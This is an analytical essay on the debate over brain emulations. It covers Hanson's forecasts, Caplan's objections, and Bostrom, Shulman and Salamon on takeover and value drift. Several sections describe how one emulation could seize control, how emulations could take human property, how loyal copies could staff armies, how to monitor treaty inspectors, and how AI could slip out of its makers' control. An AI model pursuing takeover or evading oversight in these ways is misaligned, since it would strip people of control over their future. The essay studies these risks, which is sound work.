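Hanson's comparison of emulations with short people ignores the emulations' speed and numbers. But he also asks what would happen if our children took over and refused to repay their student loans or pay for their parents' Social Security. Children do eventually hold all the power, and they mostly keep paying for both.

Hanson gave two reasons why this kind of revolt is rare. If short people killed the tall people tonight, blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would stop. Short people also have tall people among their best friends. Because he expected more violence between groups that live apart, he wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing emulations to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property.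 In a footnote, he added that a similar argument applies to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. His case for peace depended on how the two groups lived together, not on emulations being our descendants.

Integration may not protect humans if they are a minority that is slower than the majority and has fewer useful skills. The fear of being next best deters a majority from seizing a minority's property when there is no clear line between those who would lose property and those who would keep it. The line between minds with biological bodies and minds without them is unusually sharp, so emulations could seize human property fairly confident that they would keep their own. Hanson makes a better argument in *The Age of Em*, where he compares humans to retirees. We rarely kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would undermine the legal and financial system that everyone relies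 on. Emulations don't expect to become human, but they do expect to retire, since Hanson thinks their minds would lose flexibility after a few centuries of experience. If the same law protects a retired emulation's savings and a human's, emulations have a selfish reason to keep it. That reason would be much weaker if they could pass a law that took property only from humans.

Friendships between humans and emulations would be hard to maintain because the typical emulation in Hanson's book runs at a thousand times human speed. If your sister became one and you called her every week, about nineteen years would pass for her between calls. The first emulations would have human parents and spouses, but after one human month they would have lived without them for about eighty years. Some emulations could run slowly to keep up these relationships, but faster ones would make most of the decisions.

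A third protection is being useful, and this is where humans are weakest. Tall people do a lot of work that short people would miss, but humans in Hanson's scenario rely on investments, which protect them only while others respect their ownership. In the comments on *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, one contributor says that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers, and industrial societies haven't exterminated traditional farmers. Another replies that foragers survived mostly in places that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want. If the reply is right, foragers survived more because of distance than integration, and humans who own valuable assets within the emulations' economy would lack that protection.

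Integration would probably protect humans in the early years, when emulations still had human relatives, customers and judges, but it is much harder to rely on later. Hanson came close to saying so in *Fuller on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, where he wrote that the emulation era might last only a year or two, that nobody knows what would follow it, and that with enough change emulations could come to see biological humans more as we see animals.

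### From a lineage to everyone's descendants

The 1994 essay ends by advising people who don't want many copies of themselves to get used to their descendants becoming a smaller share of the world's population and wealth, "a rich but marginalized lineage". Here "descendants" has roughly its everyday meaning. Each person has a line of successors, and some lines will grow much faster than others.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls the emulations "your descendants", whoever the reader is. The book's purpose is to describe their lives, and he warns in the introduction that anyone who sees no point in imagining them should stop reading.

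In an interview in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science writer John Horgan asked Hanson where an AI's desires would come from. Hanson answered that emulations would inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. They would have mostly the same range of desires as we do, even when those desires had stopped being useful. A faithful emulation therefore passes the psychology test. But Hanson also says in the interview that most emulations would be copies of a few hundred people. Almost no reader of the book would have an emulated copy, so "your descendants" can only mean humanity's descendants, in the way that a woman without children might call the next generation ours.

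In Hanson's scenario, emulations live in a few hot, dense cities, work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day and meet mostly in virtual reality. Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Emulations are more often married, religious and conscientious than people today. Much of the work is done by "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day that retire or end by the close of it. The economy doubles every few weeks, and the entire era lasts a year or two of calendar time. Biological humans live comfortably elsewhere on their investments. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, though the total value of their holdings rises, and emulations feel gratitude towards them but not respect.

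Hanson says a world of emulations would seem no stranger to us than our world would seem to our ancestors. He thinks we differ from our ancestors mostly because people adapted to new circumstances, as when foragers became farmers, though we tend to credit moral progress. If he is right, our descendants will adapt to their own circumstances, and we shouldn't assume they have gone wrong merely because they live differently.

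Caplan disagreed about the history, because he finds Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians at least as believable as modern ones and thinks human nature hardly changes. Hanson replied that this was a tiny point in the introduction and that little else in the book depended on it. That may be true of the economics, but the claim that we would seem strange to our ancestors matters more to whether emulations are our descendants. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that strangeness doesn't rule emulations out as descendants, since a visitor from another planet would be strange too, and so might a trained model. Hanson did later also apply the language of family to trained models, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023).

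### Judging the emulation era

Hanson presents the book as a forecast and doesn't discuss whether the forecast is good news until near the end, in the chapter *Choices*. He begins there by saying that the answer depends on the criteria. People who care only about the near future will place no value on the emulation era however it turns out, while those who care mainly about the very distant future will judge it by what it leads to, which Hanson treats as beyond his scope.

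For everyone else, Hanson starts with the standards people ordinarily use. Bain and colleagues (2013) asked people to evaluate possible versions of the year 2050. Participants cared mostly about whether future people would be honest, caring and friendly, and little about future wealth, freedom, crime or disease. Hanson thinks the emulation world does well by these standards, and also by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living.

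A population of agreeable and hard-working people looks good if we judge it by warmth. But Hanson also suggests a reason we might not trust this test. He thinks we judge the far future abstractly, partly to show others that we respect the usual moral rules. A survey in which people seem indifferent to future poverty and freedom is therefore not much evidence that poverty and freedom don't matter.

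The utilitarian claim has its own difficulty. Hanson writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em" ("em" is his term for an emulation). This is unsurprising given how Carol came to dominate her profession, since anyone who thought such a life not worth living would have refused to make copies. The survivors' opinion may still be correct, because some people enjoy a life that others would hate. But this process would produce ems who say they are content under a wide range of conditions, so we can't judge how good the conditions are from their answers alone.

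Parents sometimes disown children whose values they can't accept. Hanson doesn't claim that they never should, but he closes the book by asking them to try hard to see things from the child's side first.

Hanson (2026) was still presenting the scenario in *The Age of EM*, at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on future technologies. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he says that strict control of digital minds, to keep them servile and stop their cultures from departing from ours, looks to him a lot like slavery. He also objects to people who see little value in minds that live near subsistence, because most humans lived that way until a few centuries ago. By the time of the interview in Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, his emphasis had moved to culture. He argued that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive one will probably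 replace it. If he is right, people like us could not keep control of the world for long.

Some people in the AI industry seem to look forward to the change. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports that a researcher recalled a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically.

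### Caplan's objections

Caplan, Hanson's colleague, published ten criticisms of the book on Econlib in June 2016. He first objected to the word "descendants", which to him, and he believed to almost everyone, means biological humans. Hanson claimed to avoid the philosophy of mind, but Caplan thought he had assumed that emulations are as human as anyone else. Caplan argued that a neutral author would have given half the book to the biological humans, who hardly appear in it.

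Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that a book that kept replacing "people" with "machines that act like humans" would be unreadable, and that very little happens to biological humans during the emulation era. Caplan called this bizarre in his rejoinder, Bet On It's *The Age of Em*. On Hanson's own account, the human race becomes rich and idle almost overnight. Caplan is right that a social scientist would normally be interested in how many children these people would have and what would happen to their politics and religion. Hanson's lack of interest suggests that he had already decided to treat the emulations as the main characters.

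They also disagreed about who would be in charge. Caplan thought it silly to call humans marginal if they owned most of the wealth, and noted that the people who assemble cars at General Motors don't dominate its shareholders. Hanson replied that he had taken the wording from people who complained to him about humans losing their central place. He said humans could own most of the emulation world "for a while", but he expected their share to fall. Caplan later maintained that emulations would be slaves and own nothing, so humans would keep all the wealth.

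Most of Caplan and Hanson's other disagreements depended on which people would become emulations. Caplan expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with almost no private life, and to threaten any who slacked with pain or death. Hanson said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like that, and that threats help mainly with routine physical labour. Caplan countered that the research Hanson relied on covers workers who are free to quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't free to quit and built a bomb quickly.

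Caplan's bleakest argument is that an emulation would live through many human lifetimes in a calendar year. He calculated that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be around 40 per cent. That figure corresponds to about a hundred generations. At a thousand times human speed, with twenty-five years to a generation, there would be forty generations in a year, and the chance would be about 18 per cent, which is still alarming.

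The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, whatever happened in earlier ones. A long peace might strengthen the institutions that kept it, or show that the risk had been lower than 0.5 per cent. Caplan thought the risk would more likely rise, as emulations developed an identity of their own. Neither had data, and 0.5 per cent was only an example. Hanson didn't dispute the multiplication. He said he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan asked again whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why.

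Caplan wasn't frightened, because he expected digital workers to have robot-like minds. In that case, he argued in a shorter assessment, also on Econlib, humans will stay in charge and live very well. If the workers instead have human-like minds, he thought they would probably do terrible things to the first humans who meet them, and the result could be genocide.

This is a problem for anyone who finds emulations reassuring because they are human. Ambition, resentment and loyalty to one's own group are part of human psychology, so the more fully an emulation passes the psychology test, the more reason it may have to rebel. An employer could remove those traits, or choose people who never had them, but the safer worker that resulted would have a weaker claim to be our descendant. Hanson would rightly reply that ordinary people manage to live together without being docile, but they do so among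 others who think at the same speed.

Hanson wanted critics to judge the book as a forecast. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked how his accuracy would compare with that of other social scientists given the same assignment. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that Hanson would be at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so and judged the book 80 per cent wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of Caplan's twenty-three quotations and counted disagreements in twelve of the remaining nineteen, or 63 per cent. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like, and without them the figure would be 31 per cent.

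### Two, five and 4.9

In another Econlib (2016) post, on 13 June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is, the age of emulations as the book describes it, and the same age if it ended in human extinction within a year.

Hanson protested that his values had no bearing on the quality of the book, but answered. Since the third question involved extinction, he took Caplan to be asking about the value of the entire future, and he changed the first question to match. He therefore gave his score of 2 to a future in which humans never develop emulations or any other AI and continue until they die out naturally, rather than to the present world. He gave a 5 to reaching the emulation stage with a decent chance of going further, and a 4.9 to the same future if biological humans died out a year later.

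Caplan wrote on Econlib the next day (2016) that he thought Hanson was treating the extinction of humanity as a minor drawback of progress. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand how Hanson reconciled this with his optimism about the distant future. Caplan wrote that if robots did wipe out mankind, it would be the worst thing that ever happened, and even an infinite population of emulations would not make up for it.

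Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believed it was. His own numbers partly support this. If 0 on the scale means no value, then 0.1 is an enormous loss, equal to a twentieth of the 2 points he gave to everything that humans would ever do in a world without AI. But by the same numbers, never reaching the emulation stage would lose 3 points, thirty times as much as losing every biological human after reaching it.

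Hanson also mocked Caplan for caring only about creatures made of many oxygen atoms, as if moral value depended on chemistry. The criticism fits one reading of Caplan, who did ask why mere simulations would be conscious. If emulations feel nothing, an infinite number of them is worth no more than one. But his sentence can also mean that no benefit to anyone could make up for the death of humanity, even if the emulations were conscious and happy. Evidence about consciousness might change the mind of someone who held the first view, but not of someone who held the second.

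For people who are unsure about emulations, Hanson's scores can be used in an illustrative calculation, though neither man made it. Let *p* be the probability that emulations' lives have value, which requires that they be conscious and that their lives be worth living. If their lives have value, a future in which only emulations survive is worth Hanson's 4.9. If not, nobody is left whose life matters, so count that future as 0. The expected score is then 4.9 × *p*, which is higher than the 2 points for a future without AI only if *p* is greater than 2 ÷ 4.9, or about 0.41.

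We can calculate the loss from human extinction in a similar way. Suppose humans survive alongside emulations. If the emulations turn out to have no value, the humans still have a future, which we can score at 2, the same as a future without AI. If the emulations do have value, the score is 5.

| Probability that emulations have value | Humans survive | Only emulations survive | Cost of human extinction |
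|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 0.98 | 1.62 |
| 0.41 | 3.23 | 2.01 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 2.45 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 4.70 | 4.41 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 0.10 |

Hanson's 0.1 appears only in the last row, which assumes no doubt about emulations. At even odds, losing the biological humans is about ten times as bad. Being wrong about emulations would be a disappointment if humans were still around, but the end of everything of value if they were not. So a person could share all of Hanson's values and still regard human extinction as a far worse gamble than his score suggests.

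The threshold of 0.41 depends on some debatable choices. Hanson defined 0 as the worst case, and Caplan called it hell. An empty world is surely better than hell, and if it scores 1, the threshold drops to about 0.26. If emulations were conscious and miserable, the result could be worse than an empty world, and the threshold would rise. The comparison also assumes that the alternative is never to build any AI. People might instead wait, learn more about whether emulations are conscious, and go ahead later. That option could be worth much more than 2, although Hanson's argument about delay suggests that waiting would have drawbacks.

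An expected score leaves out rights and consent, whatever numbers go into it. Caplan didn't specify how the humans in his third question would die, and Hanson answered 4.9 without asking. They might all have chosen to upload, or emulations might have killed them for their property. The score would be the same in both cases if the same emulations existed afterwards. Most people think you may not kill one person to improve the lives of several others, and they would think the same about killing eight billion to make room for trillions. Those eight billion would also have had no say in the bet that emulations can feel, and would die whether or not it was right.

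## When a world of emulations would still be a catastrophe

Bostrom and Shulman thought that a world of emulations could go permanently wrong even if the scans were accurate, the emulations were conscious, and everyone had been scanned willingly. The first emulations would be ordinary people running on computers, but one of them could still seize control, or competition could gradually change what the others are like.

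### One upload takes over

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts the ways humanity's future could fail into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much beyond their present condition. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value. Emulations can cause either a shriek or a whimper.

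Bostrom's shriek scenario starts with a successful upload that has the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. More computing power or a streamlined mental architecture makes her clever enough to improve herself, and each improved version is better at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, she may be far ahead of everyone else before they can respond. She could then invent technologies that nobody can match and, if she wished, prevent anyone else from uploading. The world would then reflect one selfish person's preferences.

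This would count as an existential risk even if nobody died, because a permanent and drastic loss of potential is enough. If the upload loved gardens and opera but had no interest in science, children or anyone's religion, it might fill the galaxy with gardens and opera houses. That galaxy might be pleasant, but it would be a tiny part of what billions of people and their successors could have made, and nobody else could change it. Bostrom adds that in the worst case, such a world would be worse than worthless.

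Her human origin doesn't make the outcome better, because she has displaced everyone else's preferences, which are human too. Bostrom's other examples of shrieks are an intolerant world government that becomes permanent and a badly programmed superintelligence that imposes mistaken goals. In all three cases, one narrow set of preferences determines the future and nobody can reverse it.

The upload succeeds only if she gets far ahead. If many emulations improved at about the same rate, they could restrain one another. Hanson doubted that any single mind would get so far ahead, and in *The Age of Em* he compared stories about an AI doing so to a comic-book plot. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that this is no stranger than Hanson's own forecast that civilisation will pass from humans to emulations in a year or two. Alexander is right that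 strangeness proves little. The outcome depends on whether one mind could keep improving itself faster than others could copy its methods, and nobody can test that yet because nobody has an emulated brain.

Society could also be careful about whom it scans. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the existing population. But an emulation's good character may not last once someone has modified its mind several times.

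### How soon a rare trait becomes the majority

A takeover requires someone ambitious, but value drift, a change in what a population cares about over generations or rounds of copying, can happen without anyone wanting it. One cause is selection among copies, which is how Carol's tolerance of low pay spread among Hanson's lawyers. Even a small difference in growth rates can be enough to cause drift.

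Suppose most lineages of copies double in number every 30 days. One lineage, which starts as one emulation in a million, gives up holidays, spends the savings on hardware and doubles every 27 days.

In 270 days, the ordinary lineages double nine times and the lineage without holidays doubles ten times, so its size relative to the others doubles. Twenty such doublings multiply its relative size by about a million, which is enough to take it from one in a million to about half the population in a little under fifteen years.

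Hardly anyone would notice for most of that time, because after ten years the lineage would still be only about 1.2 per cent of the population. Less than five years later, it would be the majority. A human family that doubled every 27 years while others doubled every 30 would have the same relative advantage, but it would take about 5,400 years to become the majority.

| Starting share of the faster lineage | Time to majority if it doubles every 27 days | Time to majority if it doubles every 15 days |
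|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 4.9 years | 199 days |
| One in a thousand | 7.4 years | 299 days |
| One in a million | 14.7 years | 598 days |

The other lineages double every 30 days throughout. Hanson thought the whole emulation era might last only a year or two, which is too short for a slight advantage to make a very rare trait common, though a large advantage might. The figures also assume that the advantage stays constant and that copies inherit the trait reliably. Copying makes the inheritance easy, but the advantage might shrink if other lineages gave up their holidays too. That would protect those lineages, but the holidays would disappear even sooner.

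### Uploads who hand over their minds

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how uploads could bring about a gradual catastrophe through a series of sensible purchases. Neuroscientists learn to isolate the parts of an emulated mind that do particular jobs and connect them to other minds. An upload who runs an accounting practice can then rent an arithmetic module that is better at sums than she is. Later she rents a language module to write her letters. Eventually, an executive module examines her goals and makes her personal decisions for her.

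Emulations become more competitive with each module they buy to do some of their thinking. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which makes minds more alike. Bostrom compares emulations who keep doing their own thinking to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they produce less than their rivals and lose ground. Eventually, there may be no work left for any mind organised like a human one.

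The resulting economy could contain systems much more intricate than anything that exists now, with no conscious being among them. Bostrom calls it, in a sense, "an uninhabited society". He sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, so he does not object to machines replacing biological humans. This world would be worthless because its machines would not be conscious, so nobody would enjoy the wealth they produced.

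Chalmers' argument about replacing neurons doesn't apply here, because it covers only replacements that preserve the brain's organisation, and outsourcing mental functions to rented modules changes that organisation. Someone can therefore be confident that a faithful emulation is conscious but doubt that a network of such modules is. Bostrom makes this doubt more plausible by pointing to companies and states, which contain conscious people but, most of us assume, have no experiences of their own.

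Separate modules might be less efficient than whole minds. A mathematical module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside. If so, minds of roughly human size and shape would survive. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to rely on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains whose parts nobody can copy or connect to parts of other brains.

Emulations might also stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. We enjoy jokes, love, games, music and friendship for their own sake, but Bostrom thinks we have these tastes because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If dull, repetitive work paid best, workers who wanted nothing else would become more common.

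A more hopeful possibility is that emulations might keep writing poetry to prove how capable they are, much as peacocks attract mates with wasteful tails that only a healthy bird can grow. Bostrom answers that much animal display exists to win mates, which copies don't need. Auditors could also inspect an emulation directly, just as lenders now look at bank statements rather than a borrower's watch. And many such displays have no value in themselves. In Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. The point about auditors is the strongest part of this answer, because an employer who can measure ability directly doesn't need poems as evidence of it.

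The hobbyists might survive and keep their property while becoming an ever smaller share of a growing population. In 2002, Bostrom thought whether this was a whimper would depend on how much potential it wasted. By 2004, he called it a disaster, because the other uploads would use up land, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Hanson advised people whose lineages shrink to get used to it. That advice is easier to accept if the growing lineages are happy and conscious, but in Bostrom's example they are not.

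### A single authority to slow the race

Bostrom rejected the idea of preventing dangerous variants from appearing. Computers could check that every copy was exact, but exact copies still learn, mature and combine their abilities in new ways. Only a society that banned nearly all experimentation could prevent every unwelcome change. In any case, some people alive today would probably copy themselves as often as they could and happily give up leisure, so dangerous variants would exist from the start.

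Instead, he proposed to change which traits succeed. Governments could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their valuable features. Firms would still outsource the tasks where doing so saved the most money, but hobbyists could afford to live.

People who value such minds could try to pay for them privately, but Bostrom gives several reasons why this might fail. Stronger competitors may steal the funders' property or get laws passed that favour themselves, and the funders' own descendants may come to want other things. There is also a free-rider problem, because a million people may want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes little difference and leaves it to the rest.

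One country couldn't solve this alone. If it taxed its most productive firms to support its poets, less scrupulous neighbours would grow faster, and the same arithmetic would apply to the countries as to the two lineages. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces. With no outside competitors, it could be less productive than possible without being outcompeted.

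Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. That is one of his examples of a shriek, so his proposed remedy for one existential risk increases another. The tax would also be hard to design, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Officials would probably have to favour minds that resembled human brains, which would protect emulations but might penalise unfamiliar minds that were just as conscious.

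He argued that we shouldn't be confident that competition will preserve what we value, but he didn't claim that it will destroy it. He seems right on that limited point. Humans came to exist because life became more complex and intelligent over a long history, but that doesn't guarantee that later competition will reward consciousness or fun.

### Who controls an emulation's desires?

Alexander worried about employers who keep a human mind whole but adjust it. Hanson had predicted some "tweaks", small changes to an emulated brain that work somewhat like psychiatric drugs. For example, emulations might suppress their sexual desires because sex takes time and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander pointed out that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already do this, so he expected the change almost immediately.

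Alexander expected stronger tweaks to follow. An employer could apply a stimulant's effect only where it improved concentration, with no body to suffer side effects, and restore a damaged worker from a backup. Controlling the brain's reward centres would go further. An emulation who controlled her own could feel delighted whenever she liked, so leisure would hardly matter. If her boss controlled them, he argued, this would be worse than slavery, because the boss could decide what she wanted.

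Hanson expected most people's objections to matter little, because an economy could copy the few people who didn't object. Alexander thought the same reasoning applied to these tweaks. He described where this might lead, using the writer Nick Land's idea of an economy that grows with no people in it. In Alexander's example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace its shareholders. Its last human customers disappear, and it sells batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials to other companies like itself. Output keeps rising but no longer benefits anyone. Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between this and a world of fully tweaked emulations.

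In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander, who had a demanding job and also wrote long essays, was just the sort of person an emulation economy would copy, and that it would be odd to find value only in his few hours of leisure. Hanson also thought human habits were more useful than Alexander allowed. Breaks seem to improve work even when people are well motivated, letting the mind wander helps people notice hidden problems, and friendship and love help them form alliances. Employers would therefore do better to adapt human minds than to strip them down, at least in the early period his book covers. He offered no assurances about the longer run.

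This is a good answer to the fear that all leisure and affection would vanish, but a weaker one to the fear about reward centres. A worker could keep her breaks and her friends, because they raise her output, and still have no say in what she wants. Alexander can stop writing essays if he gets tired of them, but her employer would control whether she could get tired of writing hers.

A commenter on Hanson's post also argued that there would be a strong financial incentive to modify emulations. If researchers found a tweak that let an emulation do the same work with 10 per cent less computing power, they could license the modified worker to a whole industry and keep part of the saving. Many people would therefore have reason to look for further tweaks, though human minds might still be hard to simplify much.

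### Copies who accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described a danger that requires no change to the brain. He argued that competition would strongly favour superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

An engineer might work best at ten in the morning, when she is rested and interested. Her employer could save her state at that moment and start a fresh copy from it for each short task. The copy would work for less than an hour before the employer deleted it and gave the hardware to another copy. Every copy would work at her best, which Shulman thought might multiply her output several times. He also imagined trying different training methods on thousands of copies, keeping the best performers as the template for the next round and deleting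 the rest.

Most people would try to escape from such a job. But a copy might accept deletion if she thought that what matters in survival is that a similar mind continues, or if she cared more about a cause than about herself. Shulman compared her to a soldier who is willing to die for her country and might do so a hundred million times, if other copies carried on her projects. Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would have a reason to encourage this attitude. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about herself.

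When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage that produces slightly more can outbid its rivals for computers. Emulations who refuse deletion may then be unable to afford the hardware they need to exist, so they would lose their majority sooner than in the example of the two lineages, where both kept growing. A government could forbid deletion, but a country that allowed it might soon be much richer and better armed.

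Shulman extended the military argument to a case in which each of two powers could completely destroy the other in a first strike, but the attacker would lose 90 per cent of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would see a 90 per cent chance of death as a strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, losing nine copies in ten might be no worse than the usual deletions, since it would soon use captured resources to replace them. A population descended from decent people could therefore start a war its ancestors would have found unthinkable.

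The same willingness to accept deletion makes loyalty easier to test. An organisation could save one emulation, put its copies through staged temptations and observe their software directly to learn how that person behaves. Later copies from the same saved state would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change them, so the organisation would replace each one after a short period of work. It could staff a police force, a civil service or an army with billions of copies of emulations that had passed these tests.

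Shulman saw that a government could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident, whether to stop people building weapons, to protect a liberal constitution or to maintain a permanent tyranny. Emulations therefore increase the danger of a singleton with bad values, but they also make it easier to form a singleton that prevents the unrestrained competition Bostrom feared.

He described how two hostile countries might use the method to enforce a treaty. Each sends inspectors copied from a lineage it trusts, and they work in joint teams. Both countries can check the program that runs the teams, and any member can warn the outside world of a violation. The inspectors may send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to hide codes in them. Their employers also regularly return them to earlier saved states, which is impossible with human inspectors, so a country can admit them with less fear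 that they will use what they learn to attack it.

Emulations would still have to agree on such arrangements before competition changed them too much. Shulman therefore recommended carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest ones. If those first emulations were benevolent, the groups that grew from them might keep more of what people value.

### Hanson on the cost of shared values

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepted that creatures with the same values can coordinate more easily, but doubted that this would produce coordination on the scale of a civilisation. Both evolution and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a species do, and a sports team or a firm shares them more than a nation does. In large systems, different parts adapt to different conditions, so their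 aims diverge, and finding and correcting the differences takes resources.

He also thought Shulman underestimated the drawbacks of frequent deletion. If copies of one worker learn different jobs, it may be impossible to merge their new skills back into a single mind. An organisation that keeps restarting the same all-round worker may lose to one whose specialists go on learning. Testing people for extreme loyalty could also have a drawback, because human minds are already well adapted to small, loyal teams, and pushing them further might make them less mentally agile.

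Hanson argued that property, contracts and trade already provide many of the benefits Shulman wanted. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but it wouldn't require devotion to a group. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect them from strangers, and applying it among copies of one person would cost little more. Hanson accepted that firms would often employ many copies of the same trained worker and that these would coordinate a bit better than other colleagues, but he saw no reason to expect one lineage to run the world.

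Hanson's point about learning is convincing for most of the economy. A firm that wiped its designers' or scientists' memories every evening would soon fall behind. The point applies much less to firing squads or border guards. Their employers may care more about obedience than about new ideas, and could let a few specialists keep learning while resetting everyone with a weapon each morning. A lineage could therefore control a country's armed forces without taking over its economy.

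His historical evidence is also less reassuring than it first appears. Large human organisations have struggled to keep their members loyal, but they had to recruit different people and trust them for years. None could copy a proven loyalist or undo a member's change of heart. One of Hanson's readers also observed that members needn't agree about everything, as long as they put the orders of a particular hierarchy above their own lives. Copies could therefore disagree about music and religion and still obey the same general.

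The contracts Hanson preferred need courts and police to enforce them. If those police are copies of one person, everyone else's property depends on those copies staying honest. Shulman hasn't shown that competition would lead to a single worldwide superorganism, and Hanson gives good reasons to doubt it. But even a small, uniform group could cause a catastrophe if it controlled the weapons. A constitution that required police and soldiers to come from many unrelated lineages would reduce that danger, but would make them harder to test.

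### A stage on the way to something else

Emulations may not run the world for long enough to change in these ways. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that a world of emulations would not be stable. If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a human mind can, emulations of them can design it faster. An emulation world must therefore end up with either AGI or a lasting halt to AGI research.

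A succession by descendants could still end in replacement. Emulations might be our descendants by every reasonable test, then build an AI with goals they didn't intend and lose control to it. They would also have more subjective time in each calendar year to make that mistake.

Salamon nevertheless thought that emulations would probably improve the chances of a good outcome. We know far more about human psychology than about the motives of an unfamiliar AI, so people could prepare institutions for emulations in advance. She also used the race to build the atomic bomb as an example, putting the American lead at four years. If the leading country had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than human brains, they would experience those four years as 4,000 years to work on safety. Computers would also seem to improve more slowly to such fast minds, so they could keep better track of AI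 experiments.

Those 4,000 years would help only if the leader kept its advantage and used it for safety, which a government in an arms race might not do. The emulations would also have to stay sane and trustworthy for all that time. Restoring them from saved copies could help, but they would lose some of what they had learned. Salamon noted that although a brain is poorly organised for self-improvement, researchers could test variations on copies. She also noted that editing could quickly make minds inhuman.

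She was least sure that anyone could make emulation arrive first. Better computers, brain scans and models of neurons all help emulation, but they also help researchers build AI that borrows ideas from the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a finished emulation would be very useful, but that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would mostly speed up other AI. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll in which the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. The poll shows what one self-selected group hoped for, and doesn't answer the objection about partial progress.

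### What earlier generations could choose

Most of these arguments compare the emulation era with a future that people would have chosen. Ben Garfinkel questioned that comparison in a discussion of AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that disease, slavery and stricter social hierarchies would spread with it. Nobody really chose the modern world either. He argued that no generation gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or societies drift at random, so it isn't clear what "losing control" of it would mean.

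By this standard, a world of emulations would not be a catastrophe just because they lived in ways we dislike. But the comparison doesn't mean we must approve of every change, either. Alexander complained that people who say they welcome their descendants' values usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalled a science-fiction story about a future in which rape was legal. It made readers furious with its author, because they were willing to accept change only in the directions they already favoured.

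Garfinkel suggested more precise ways AI might make things unusually bad. Even the most powerful people might have very little influence over their own lives, future people might be especially dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time. He pointed out that any of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended.

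They apply to emulations too, though some work better than others. Dissatisfaction is a poor warning sign, because selection favours contented emulations, and an employer with access to their reward centres could make them content with almost anything. A lack of influence over one's own life is a better sign. Hunter-gatherers had no control over the coming of agriculture, but unlike Alexander's worker, they could walk away from a quarrel or change their minds about what they wanted. The missed opportunity is close to Bostrom's concern, since only a coordinated society could choose which traits competition rewards. But as Garfinkel noted, it counts as a loss only if the people who took control would choose something better than what would have happened anyway.

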